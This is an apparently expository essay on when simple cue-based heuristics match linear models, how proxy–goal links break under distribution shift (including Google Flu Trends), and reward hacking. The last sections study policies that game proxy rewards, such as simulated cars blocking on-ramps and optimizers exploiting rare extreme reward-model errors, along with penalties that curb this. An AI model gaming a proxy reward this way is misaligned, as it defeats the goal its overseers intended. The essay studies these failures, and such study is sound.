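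A lexicographic rule that checks cues in order of weight must choose the cumulatively dominant option, since the first cue that differs also produces the first lead in the running total. Equal weighting compares only the final totals, so it either chooses the same option or finds a tie. Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005) analysed how such rules perform on yes/no cues in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*.

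With *noncompensatory weights*, such as 8, 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best and the linear rule always agree, even without dominance. In the earlier comparison of two German towns, Town A's lead in the running total goes 0, 1, 0, −1, so neither town cumulatively dominates the other. Both rules still choose A.

This guarantee holds only for yes/no cues. With numeric cues, a lead of 0.1 on a cue with a weight of 8 adds 0.8 to the sum, which is less than the 4 lost from a deficit of 1 on a cue with a weight of 4.

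Şimşek also defines an approximate version of dominance for cases such as nine cues out of ten favouring A. It treats the size of each weighted difference as an independent random draw between 0 and 1. With p cues in favour and n against, the sum is then roughly normal, with a mean of (p − n)/2 and a variance of (p + n)/12. A approximately dominates B if the sum has at least a 99% chance of being positive. (The paper prints p² + n² in the variance, which must be a slip. With p + n, five cues against one pass the test and four against one just miss it, which fits Şimşek's report that the approximation mattered only in datasets with six or more cues.)

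### Fifty-one real datasets

To find out how common these structures are, Şimşek collected 51 datasets from fields such as biology, economics, medicine and sports. Each had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues. Şimşek analysed each dataset in its original, mostly numeric form and again after splitting every numeric cue at its median into a yes/no cue. Şimşek fitted the linear rule by regression with a penalty on large weights and tested it only on pairs of objects not used to fit it.

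| Average across datasets | Numeric cues | Yes/no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with simple dominance | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| Pairs with approximate cumulative dominance | 74% | 92% |
| Pairs where the first cue that differs decides as the linear rule would | 83% | 93% |
| Lexicographic rule's accuracy as a share of the linear rule's | 93.5% | 97.6% |
| Linear models with noncompensatory weights | – | 17% |

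On its own, the last row would lead readers to underestimate how often one cue decides. In 32 of the 51 datasets, fewer than 1% of the fitted models had noncompensatory weights, yet the first cue that differed nearly always gave the same decision as the full rule. Agreement is common without such weights because the lower cues can overturn the first only by jointly opposing it. For example, suppose the weights are a flatter 4, 3, 2 and 2, and the top cue favours A. The other three cues can each favour A, favour B or be tied, which makes 27 combinations. Only three of these reverse the decision, and one produces a tie. Positive correlations among the cues make those combinations rarer still.

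The yes/no figures partly reflect the information lost by splitting numeric cues into two values. The dominance counts include pairs that tie on every cue, which are more common with yes/no cues. The linear rule was also less accurate with yes/no cues, averaging 74% against 79% with numeric cues. Multiplying these averages by the lexicographic rule's relative accuracies gives it an accuracy of about 74% with numeric cues and 72% with yes/no cues. So the lexicographic rule came closer to the linear rule in the yes/no data, but it did not become more accurate.

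With numeric cues, the share of pairs in which the first differing cue agreed with the linear rule ranged from 49% to 99% across datasets. In one numeric dataset, the lexicographic rule had 51% of the linear rule's accuracy, so it did no better than guessing.

These lexicographic rules took their cue directions and order from the fitted linear rule. As Şimşek acknowledges, the results show that simple rules can succeed by copying the linear rule, not that they necessarily do. A rule that learns its own directions and order could do worse, or it could do better if the linear rule's weights are poor.

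### Why ignoring cues can improve prediction

With unlimited data, the best linear rule is at least as accurate as any simplification of it. With a small sample, the learner has to estimate the weights, and estimates can be far off. Suppose that one draws many training samples of the same size from one environment and fits the same kind of model to each. The expected squared error on new cases then has three parts:

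expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the models' average prediction and the best possible prediction from the cues. Variance is how much the predictions scatter around that average from one sample to the next. A model that leaves out useful cues has more bias, but it usually has less variance because it has fewer quantities to estimate.

A rough calculation shows when leaving out a cue pays. Assume a linear goal, standardized cues, a noise variance of σ² and n training cases, with n much larger than the number of cues. In ordinary regression, each weight that the learner has to estimate adds about σ²/n to the expected error. Leaving out a cue with a true weight of β avoids this but adds β²(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the cue's variation that the other cues predict. Including the cue therefore helps only if

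β²(1 − R²) > σ²/n

With β = 0.1 and σ² = 0.5, a cue that is independent of the others is worth including once there are more than 50 cases. If the other cues predict three quarters of a cue's variation, the learner needs more than 200 cases to justify including it.

Empirical work on equal weighting points to the same factors. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, report from earlier research that equal weighting tends to beat regression when the cues explain no more than half of the variation in the goal, there are ten or fewer objects per cue, and the cues correlate with one another. They call it a *less-is-more* effect when additional information or computation lowers accuracy, even if it takes no effort.

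Their main example is a 1999 comparison by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who fitted several rules to half of the objects in each of 20 datasets and tested them on the other half. With yes/no cues, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, equal weighting 69% and regression 68%. Regression had fitted the training half better than the other two, which suggests it had overfitted by picking up accidental patterns in the sample. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two used every cue, an average of 7.7.

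The same comparison also contains evidence that ignoring cues doesn't always help. With numeric cues, regression and take-the-best tied at 76%. Naive Bayes uses every cue but ignores the correlations among them, which helped it reach 73% with yes/no cues, more than take-the-best.

### Learning from two to ten objects

The advantage of simple rules is clearer with very little data. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, used 19 of the same datasets but trained the rules on only two to ten objects, repeating each test 5,000 times. Take-the-best with numeric cues reached 74% after seven objects, close to the 76% it reached with half of all the objects. With five to ten training objects, it beat the next best method by at least five percentage points. Regression with numeric cues needed nine objects to overtake equal weighting.

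A sample of seven objects rarely shows the correct order of the cues. Even with eight, the cue that take-the-best looked up first was the most valid one only about half the time. The researchers found that errors in the order had little effect on accuracy, with correlations below 0.2. Getting the cues' directions right mattered much more. Samples of two objects gave the correct direction for about 60% of cues, and samples of ten did so for about 80%.

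Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, explain mathematically why a few cases go so far. Suppose that a cue points the right way in a proportion p of comparisons, and that a learner takes its direction from a single comparison. The learner gets the direction right with probability p, and then decides a new case correctly with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a cue is right 80% of the time, inferring its direction from one comparison gives an expected accuracy of 68%. Taking the majority of three comparisons raises this to 74%, against a maximum of 80%. If a cue is right only 60% of the time, three comparisons give just 53%, but getting a weak cue's direction wrong also reduces accuracy less.

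Using a cue in the wrong direction can be worse than having no information. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked 50 students to guess the directions of 51 cues in ten of the datasets. In seven of these, take-the-best was as accurate with the majority's guesses (68%) as when it learned from half of the objects. In the other three, where the students' intuitions were often wrong, its accuracy was 42%, below chance. In the highway data, for example, lower speed limits went with more accidents, though the opposite seems natural.

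The evidence is less clear on which simple rule is best for tiny samples. Across 63 datasets, Şimşek and Buckmann found that equal weighting was generally the most accurate when there were very few training cases. Katsikopoulos and colleagues had favoured take-the-best, but they gave it numeric cues and tested equal weighting only with yes/no cues. The studies also measured sample size differently. Seven objects make 21 pairs, whereas Şimşek and Buckmann used each object in only one comparison.

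When the rules could learn from half of the objects in Şimşek and Buckmann's data, their accuracy differed little. Logistic regression was right 74.7% of the time, take-the-best 74.3%, the single best cue 73.4% and equal weighting 72.5%. One cue was therefore nearly enough on average across the datasets.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Ordinary regression is a weak opponent in these contests because nothing restrains its weights when data are scarce. A common remedy is *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights w that minimize

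(squared error on the training data) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

A larger penalty θ keeps the weights closer to zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, an assumption about the weights that the learner makes before seeing any data, and a larger θ is a stronger prior.

Parpart, Jones and Love proved in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018) that familiar heuristics are the limits of such models. Their first model is a form of ridge regression in which the learner knows the direction of each cue in advance. As the prior becomes stronger, the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach 1. Only relative weights affect a choice, so in the limit the model weights all cues equally, regardless of the training data.

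A second model penalizes only the adjustments that regression makes for correlations among cues. As the penalty grows without limit, each cue's weight comes to depend only on its own validity, v, which is the proportion of correct choices the cue makes when its value differs between the options. The weight is proportional to 2v − 1. Parpart and colleagues get take-the-best by combining this prior with a decision rule that follows the single strongest signal. When they use a majority vote instead, the same prior leads to equal weighting.

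Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 datasets from 1999. In every dataset, and for the first model at every sample size (10, 20 or 115 comparisons), some intermediate strength of the prior predicted better than the heuristic, which corresponds to the prior at its extreme strength. They conclude that ignoring information is rarely if ever optimal, and that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions roughly suit the environment. Sample size matters largely as the bias–variance account predicts. On house-price data, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 comparisons but lost to it after 100.

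Ordinary regression did worse than equal weighting when both had to learn the cue directions, but when the researchers supplied the directions, a regression with almost no prior did better than equal weighting. Much of regression's disadvantage in small samples therefore seems to come from giving cues the wrong sign, which helps to explain the earlier less-is-more effects.

The case for intermediate priors has some limits. Parpart and colleagues compared many prior strengths and picked the best by its results on test data, but in practice a learner has to choose the strength from the training data and may choose wrongly. They also split the data by pairs, so the same house could appear in both training and test comparisons. This makes the test easier than predicting prices for new houses, and it may favour the more flexible models.

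Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, made the choice of strength less risky. They changed the penalty so that the weights shrink towards those of a heuristic instead of towards zero:

(squared error on the training data) + θ × (sum of squared distances from the heuristic's weights)

The target weights are all the same size for equal weighting, while for take-the-best they double with each step up the order of validity, which makes them noncompensatory. With 50 training pairs from each of the 20 datasets, these models predicted well at every penalty, because even an extreme penalty left them with a sensible heuristic. Ridge regression did well overall but got worse at high penalties. Shrinking towards regression weights in a shuffled order was not robust either, so the improvement depended on the content of the prior.

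A Bayesian model can also base each decision on a single cue. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) describes a model that learns a probability distribution over cue orders and directions. On four datasets, it did about as well as ordinary take-the-best or better, and it beat logistic regression on three.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Gigerenzer and Brighton are right that extra cues can worsen the predictions of a learner that relies too heavily on its sample. Parpart and colleagues show that a learner with a suitable prior can use the same cues, although someone with little data may not know which prior is suitable. A neural network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights much like ridge regression's, resembles the intermediate models more than either extreme, though it won't necessarily give the most valid cue the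 most weight.

### An argument from uncertainty about one's own evidence

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) claims a more fundamental justification for stopping early. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions and gather evidence to minimize a quantity called expected free energy. The agent in the paper is unsure how reliable its evidence is. With each further cue, it learns something about the world but also becomes more committed to a particular view of that reliability, which the theory counts as a penalty. When the agent is uncertain enough, the penalty for another cue eventually exceeds the benefit, and it stops.

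The mathematical link to take-the-best is much narrower than this suggests. Bogdan proves that the agent and take-the-best make identical choices if the log-odds of each cue's validity, ln(v/(1 − v)), exceed the sum of the log-odds of all the less valid cues. Validities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7 satisfy this, since 2.94 is more than 1.39 + 0.85, but validities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 do not. This is the noncompensatory condition again, with log-odds as the weights. Later cues then cannot reverse the choice favored by the first, so the agent and take-the-best agree wherever the agent stops.

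Bogdan notes that that condition does not depend on the agent's uncertainty about its own reliability. In the simpler version of the model with yes/no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was the best policy in only 40 of 1,875 settings. The early stopping also depends on treating commitment as undesirable in itself, and Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if the agent simply maximized expected utility. The derivation is therefore little help in predicting when one cue will be more accurate than several.

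### What to record about a dataset

A forecaster judging whether a few cues could account for most of a model's accuracy should first record the number of cues and the number of independent objects in the training data. Counting pairs of objects instead would exaggerate the evidence. The house-price data, for example, contain 231 pairs but only 22 houses. With ten cues, that is 2.2 houses per cue, well within the range where estimated weights are unreliable. For images or text, the number of cues is harder to define, and the forecaster may have to list candidate cues by hand.

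The forecaster should also record how often the top cue differs between two objects, and how often the first cue that differs gives the same answer as a rule that uses all the cues. These two shares can be very different. A yes/no cue that splits the 22 houses evenly differs in only 121 of the 231 pairs, or 52%, so even a perfect yes/no cue leaves nearly half of the decisions to the cues below it. A numeric cue differs in almost every pair. A penalized regression is a suitable rule for combining all the cues, provided the forecaster fits it to one set of objects and compares the answers on another.

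If the first differing cue nearly always agrees with the full rule, a model that ignores the other cues will lose little accuracy in this environment. A forecaster can keep a list of the pairs where the two disagree and use it later to test which rule a model follows. These pairs made up an average of about 7% of the total in Şimşek's yes/no datasets and 17% in the numeric ones.

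## Judging whether the link between proxy and goal will survive a shift

A proxy can be nearly as accurate as the core cue in training and close to useless after deployment. A constructed example with normally distributed variables shows how. Suppose that the core cue correlates 0.8 with the goal. The proxy has no connection of its own with the goal and carries information about it only through the core cue, with which it correlates at r. The standardized proxy then equals r times the core cue plus an error that is independent of both the core cue and the goal. Because the error adds nothing to the proxy's covariance with the goal,

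correlation of the proxy with the goal = 0.8 × r

The arcsine formula converts this into the share of correct choices between two random options. The last column is for a model that adds both cues with equal weights, which gives a correlation with the goal of 0.8 × √((1 + r)/2).

| r | Core cue alone | Proxy alone | Both, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 79.5% | 77.5% | 79.0% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
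| 0.5 | 79.5% | 63.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 55.1% | 71.3% |
| 0 | 79.5% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| −0.5 | 79.5% | 36.9% | 63.1% |

If r is 0.95 in training, the proxy is only two percentage points less accurate than the core cue, and few tests would detect the gap. The two rules agree on 90% of choices, and even a tester who ran both on the same pairs would need about 1,900 pairs for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If r then falls to 0.2 after deployment, the proxy is right 55% of the time, while the core cue remains as accurate as before.

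Redundancy with the core cue keeps the proxy valid while it lasts, but it also hides the risk. The proxy's validity of 0.76 comes entirely from its correlation with the core cue, and a list of training validities doesn't show this. A regression on both cues could show this, since the true weights are 0.8 for the core cue and zero for the proxy, but redundancy also makes the weights hard to estimate. At r = 0.95, their standard errors are 3.2 times as large as they would be for uncorrelated cues, or about 0.19 with 100 training cases, so the proxy could easily get a weight of 0.2 by chance.

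### Why a proxy correlates with the goal

Whether r is likely to fall depends on what produced the correlation. There are four main possibilities.

| Reason for the correlation | Example | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy causes the goal | Hours of practice and a driver's skill | The mechanism changes, for instance because drivers switch to a vehicle they did not practise on |
| The goal causes the proxy | Flu cases and searches for flu symptoms | Something else starts to produce the proxy, such as news coverage |
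| Both have a common cause | Flu cases and searches for "Christmas" | One of them changes for a separate reason, such as an epidemic in summer |
| Someone selected cases in which they go together | Waterbirds and water in a dataset of edited photographs | The selection rule changes |

The Christmas example comes from *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024), which mentions it as a search term that can track an illness without being related to it. The searches and the illness presumably rise together because both are more common in winter.

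When the goal causes the proxy, the link between them can weaken even if the goal still affects the proxy in the same way. Suppose the volume of flu searches is the sum of the flu level and searches made for unrelated reasons. If the variance of the unrelated searches is a quarter of the variance in flu, the correlation between search volume and flu is 0.89, and the week with more searches is the worse of two flu weeks 85% of the time. If news coverage raises the variance of the unrelated searches to four times that of flu, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the accuracy to 65%, although people with flu search exactly as they did before. A change in how common the goal is can have a similar effect. If a test is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, 90% of those who test positive are sick when half of those tested are sick, but only 8% are when one in a hundred is.

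A correlation due to selection is the most fragile of the four, because nothing outside the dataset maintains it. In CoinRun, the software that generated the training levels put the coin at the far right, and the link ended when the researchers changed that setting. Selection can also happen by accident. If a firm hires people who have either excellent grades or excellent references, the two will tend to be negatively correlated among its employees even if they are unrelated among applicants. A model trained on employee records would then learn a correlation that does not exist among the applicants it has to judge.

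A cue that causes the goal is usually the safest, but its correlation with the goal can still change. In the example above, if the core cue varied half as much after deployment and its effect on the goal stayed the same, its correlation with the goal would fall from 0.8 to 0.55 and its accuracy from 79.5% to 69%. Causal cues are also safer when a model acts to change them, because changing the cue changes the goal too. For example, making people practise more improves their driving, but making them search for flu symptoms doesn't give them the flu.

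### Testing whether a link is the same everywhere

Data from one environment rarely show which of these reasons applies, but data from several environments, such as different hospitals, years or cameras, can rule some of them out. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) explains that if environments differ because of interventions on variables other than the goal, the mechanism that produces the goal from its direct causes is the same in all of them, while associations that run through other variables generally change. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies this by testing, for each possible set of cues, whether the goal's distribution given those cues is the same in every environment. It then reports the cues that belong to every set that passes.

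Suppose r is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.6 in another. The slope for predicting the goal from the proxy is then 0.76 in the first and 0.48 in the second, so the proxy alone fails the test. The core cue passes, with a slope of 0.8 in both, and so do the two cues together, because the proxy adds nothing to the core cue. But the empty set also passes, because the goal's overall distribution is the same in both environments. Because that set contains no cues, the procedure would report none. It could single out the core cue only if the core cue's distribution also differed between the environments. More generally, *What Environment Invariance Identifies* proves that the goal's direct causes are the unique minimal set that passes, but only under certain conditions on the environments.

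With few environments, the test can easily miss a shortcut. If r is 0.95 in all of them, the proxy passes, and more data from the same environments does not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a result of this kind for environments that differ only in how the label shifts the shortcut features. If that shift is the same in every environment, no sample size is enough to separate the stable features from the shortcuts. The paper's condition for exposing every shortcut is that the differences between environments cover all the directions in which the shortcuts vary. E environments supply at most E − 1 independent differences, so ten independent shortcuts require at least eleven environments, unless the shortcuts vary in some simpler pattern.

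Training methods based on the same idea have similar problems. The best-known method, invariant risk minimization, looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs features that include environment-dependent cues but still look invariant in training. These features also have lower error than the truly invariant ones, so a method that selects for low error will choose them. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), a version with a linear final layer can fail even with unlimited data from infinitely many training environments. Testing sets of cues one by one is also impractical, since twenty cues already form more than a million sets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) separates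 this computational problem from the statistical one. Finitely many environments can in principle be enough to identify the right cues, given unlimited samples and a suitable condition on the environments.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classification, notes that a stable causal mechanism need not give a stable best predictor when some causes are missing from the data. If an unmeasured cause shifts, even a cue that directly causes the goal may fail the test. Dropping every cue that fails can also be too cautious. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that such cues may carry information about the missing causes, and that methods which discard them often predict worse than ordinary training if the links survive the shift.

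A failed test is more informative than a passed one because it shows that the link can change, and by roughly how much. If the link holds across three hospitals, that is evidence only about shifts similar to the differences between them.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched a service in 2008 that estimated current flu levels from web searches. Its engineers chose 45 search queries out of 50 million for how well they tracked official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and used them to estimate the percentage of US doctor visits related to flu. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. When they tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

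Google's flu model missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and Google then raised the number of search queries it used to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, in some weeks by more than 50%. Google updated the model twice more and stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compares Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single data point. This recency rule predicts that the percentage of flu-related visits this week will equal the latest CDC figure, which is a week old. The comparison covers every week for which Google's estimates exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. Because the CDC later revises its figures, the researchers repeated the analysis with the initial reports, which are closer to what a forecaster would have had at the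 time.

| Method | Average error, final CDC figures | Average error, initial CDC figures |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 points | 0.42 points |
| Recency rule | 0.20 points | 0.27 points |
| Regression on the same data point | about 0.20 points | 0.24 points |
| Same week of the previous year | 0.73 points | – |
| Always predicting zero | – | 1.94 points |

*Psychological AI* reports that the average error was 9% of the true value for the recency rule and 20% for Google Flu Trends, and that the rule did better in every year.

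Several of the links described earlier seem to have failed. Swine flu spread in the summer, but the training data came from years in which flu peaked in winter, so any query that had tracked the season was misleading. *Continuous Artificial Prediction Markets as a Syndromic Surveillance Technique* (2020) quotes a different explanation from Google's own team for the later overestimates. The team found that heavy media coverage of a severe flu season had led users to search for flu-related terms over an extended period, which meant that searches reflected the news as well as flu.

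No one could have predicted this from the early correlation of 0.97. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that correlation is also unaffected by errors in the overall level. Predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

The searches still contained useful information, and Google Flu Trends failed mainly because it treated the link between searches and flu as fixed. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates with a model that combined them with the CDC's figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012/13 season, when the original errors were large. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that keeps re-estimating how searches and past flu levels relate to current ones. Adding the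 search data reduced its average error by 16% to 53%, depending on the training window's length, compared with using past flu levels alone. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, blame the original design, which merged all the queries into one variable and so could not follow changes in how people search.

### Are simple rules more robust to change?

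Researchers on heuristics have often argued that simple rules work better than complicated ones when conditions change. Lee and Zhang (2012) state the argument in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*: a complicated strategy works well where it was developed but often fails elsewhere, while a simple one that relies on a few stable features is likely to keep working. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call a version of this the unstable-world principle. As evidence, they cite a review by William Sherden, who found that economists' forecasts were more accurate than simple rules for stable quantities such as government spending but less accurate for volatile ones such as interest rates.

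The flu comparison supports the principle less than it seems to. The recency rule uses a recent measurement of the goal itself, whereas Google's model used only proxies for it. A slightly more complex two-parameter regression on the same measurement did as well as the recency rule.

In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the economist Jennifer Castle (2021) argues that the important property is adaptability, not simplicity. She considers a quantity whose average suddenly shifts. A model that assumes the old average makes the same error every week until someone updates it, but the recency rule, which predicts from last week's figure, makes that error once and then starts from the new level. Its forecasts are noisier, because last week's figure contains a random error of its own.

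It is easy to work out when the price is worth paying. Suppose that weekly figures vary independently around their average with variance σ², and that the average jumps by δ. A model that uses the old average has an expected squared error of σ² before the jump and σ² + δ² after it. The recency rule has 2σ² in every week, plus δ² in the week of the jump. If n of N weeks fall after the jump, the recency rule has the smaller total error when

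(n − 1)δ² > Nσ²

For a jump of three standard deviations, the new level must last at least 13 of 100 weeks. Without a jump, the recency rule's squared error is twice as large.

Castle also gives examples where simple rules fail. Predicting a constant average is about as simple as a model can be, but it is useless for most quantities whose level changes. The recency rule cannot keep up with an epidemic that is growing exponentially. A highly complex model also won a recent large forecasting competition.

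Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agree that simple and complex models each do best in some situations. They tried a rule that assumes the latest trend will continue, but it was at most slightly more accurate than the original. They distinguish between testing a model on new cases from the same population and testing it on a different population, such as future cases. The bias–variance argument for simple rules concerns the first kind of test. The cues in a model with few parameters can still lose their connection with the goal. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, identify a related gap in the research, which has mostly described the structure of environments and needs theories of what produces it.

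The opening example tests the claim directly. When r falls from 0.95 to 0.2, a rule that uses only the proxy loses 22 percentage points, one that adds up both cues loses eight, and one that uses only the core cue loses nothing. The two single-cue rules are equally simple, so the difference between them comes from which cue they use. If a forecaster does not know which links will last, relying on several cues whose links could break separately is safer than relying on one. A trained network often cannot adapt, because its weights are usually fixed and it may receive no data on the goal after deployment.

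### Shifts that a model causes by optimizing

A model that takes actions can itself break the link between proxy and goal by seeking out situations in which the proxy is high. In a traffic simulation, a designer might reward self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles as a proxy for short commutes. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on this reward learn to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

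*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a base policy, a reference way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward function is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward (the intended goal) over the states and actions that the base policy encounters. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. This definition of a proxy does not limit how far the two rewards can diverge in situations that the base policy never encounters.

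The true reward at risk depends on how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy is in each state and takes each action there. They divide the new policy's frequency for each state and action by the base policy's, average these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. If the new policy confines itself to situations that make up half of the base policy's behaviour, and keeps their usual proportions, χ² is 1. If those situations make up only a quarter, χ² is 3.

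Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its reward under the base policy. The proof uses the difference between the standardized proxy reward and r times the standardized true reward. Under the base policy, this difference has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². The proxy gain minus r times the true gain therefore cannot exceed √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

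Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. At χ² = 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. This is the largest gain it can guarantee here, since a policy cannot raise the proxy by that much with a smaller χ². The guarantee falls to zero at χ² ≈ 2.8, when the policy is restricted to about 26% of the base policy's behaviour.

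Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the same example, the two bounds are:

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
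| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The tighter bound helps most when the policy stays close to the base policy, but it becomes negative at the same point as the looser bound. When a bound is negative, the correlation no longer rules out a fall in the true reward, though the reward will not necessarily fall. Neither bound applies if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does.

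Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method that maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They compared it with a penalty on the KL divergence between the policies' action choices. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. Penalizing it is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to score well on a reward model that predicts human preferences. Each figure is the median true reward from five training runs, and higher is better.

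| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

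Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing it without a penalty always produced a policy that did worse than the base policy. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all five environments, although in the pandemic simulation it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The glucose simulation shows why it matters whether a penalty applies to actions or to occupancy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step differs little from the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

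These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer would not know. In RLHF, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. Liu and colleagues instead trained policies against the worst reward that fits an assumed correlation r, and these policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the χ² penalty. They also chose r by its worst-case results, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They found that policies trained with the χ² penalty still visited some situations that the base policy never meets, because the network that estimates the divergence had not trained for long enough.

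### Rare cases with extreme errors

A penalty can fail if the proxy is wildly wrong in a few rare cases. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. They prove that, with such an error, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while getting no more true reward than the base policy.

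For example, suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could make errors above 100 happen 1% of the time instead of once in a million. This would add about 1.5 to the average proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.08. If it instead made errors above 10,000 happen once in 10,000 cases, the gain would still be about 1.5, but the KL divergence would be only 0.002. The χ² divergence would rise from about 100 to about 10,000. A χ² penalty would therefore discourage this strategy in theory, but only if its estimate of χ² picked up such rare events. Liu and colleagues suspect that their estimates may have missed some.

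If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the KL penalty leads to ever higher true reward. To find out whether errors are light-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal in most of their samples, and one sample was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This suggests light-tailed errors, though two fairly small models are weak evidence about others, and the researchers expect real errors not to be independent of the true reward.

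Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the proxy's error are independent. (Goodhart's law says that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.) They model optimization as keeping only the cases in which the proxy exceeds a rising threshold. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the threshold, but its correlation with the proxy among the remaining cases falls toward zero. They call this benign. For instance, if the overall correlation is 0.8, it is only 0.33 among cases in which the proxy is more than three standard deviations above its mean, but the goal in those cases still averages 2.6 standard deviations above its own mean.

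*Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over recent training steps, and treats a drift towards zero as a sign of over-optimization. But Majka and El-Mhamdi's result implies that this drift can also occur while the goal is still improving. *Better Call Reward*'s other measure avoids this problem by comparing how much the two rewards have risen since the start of training. Both measures require a sample of true rewards.

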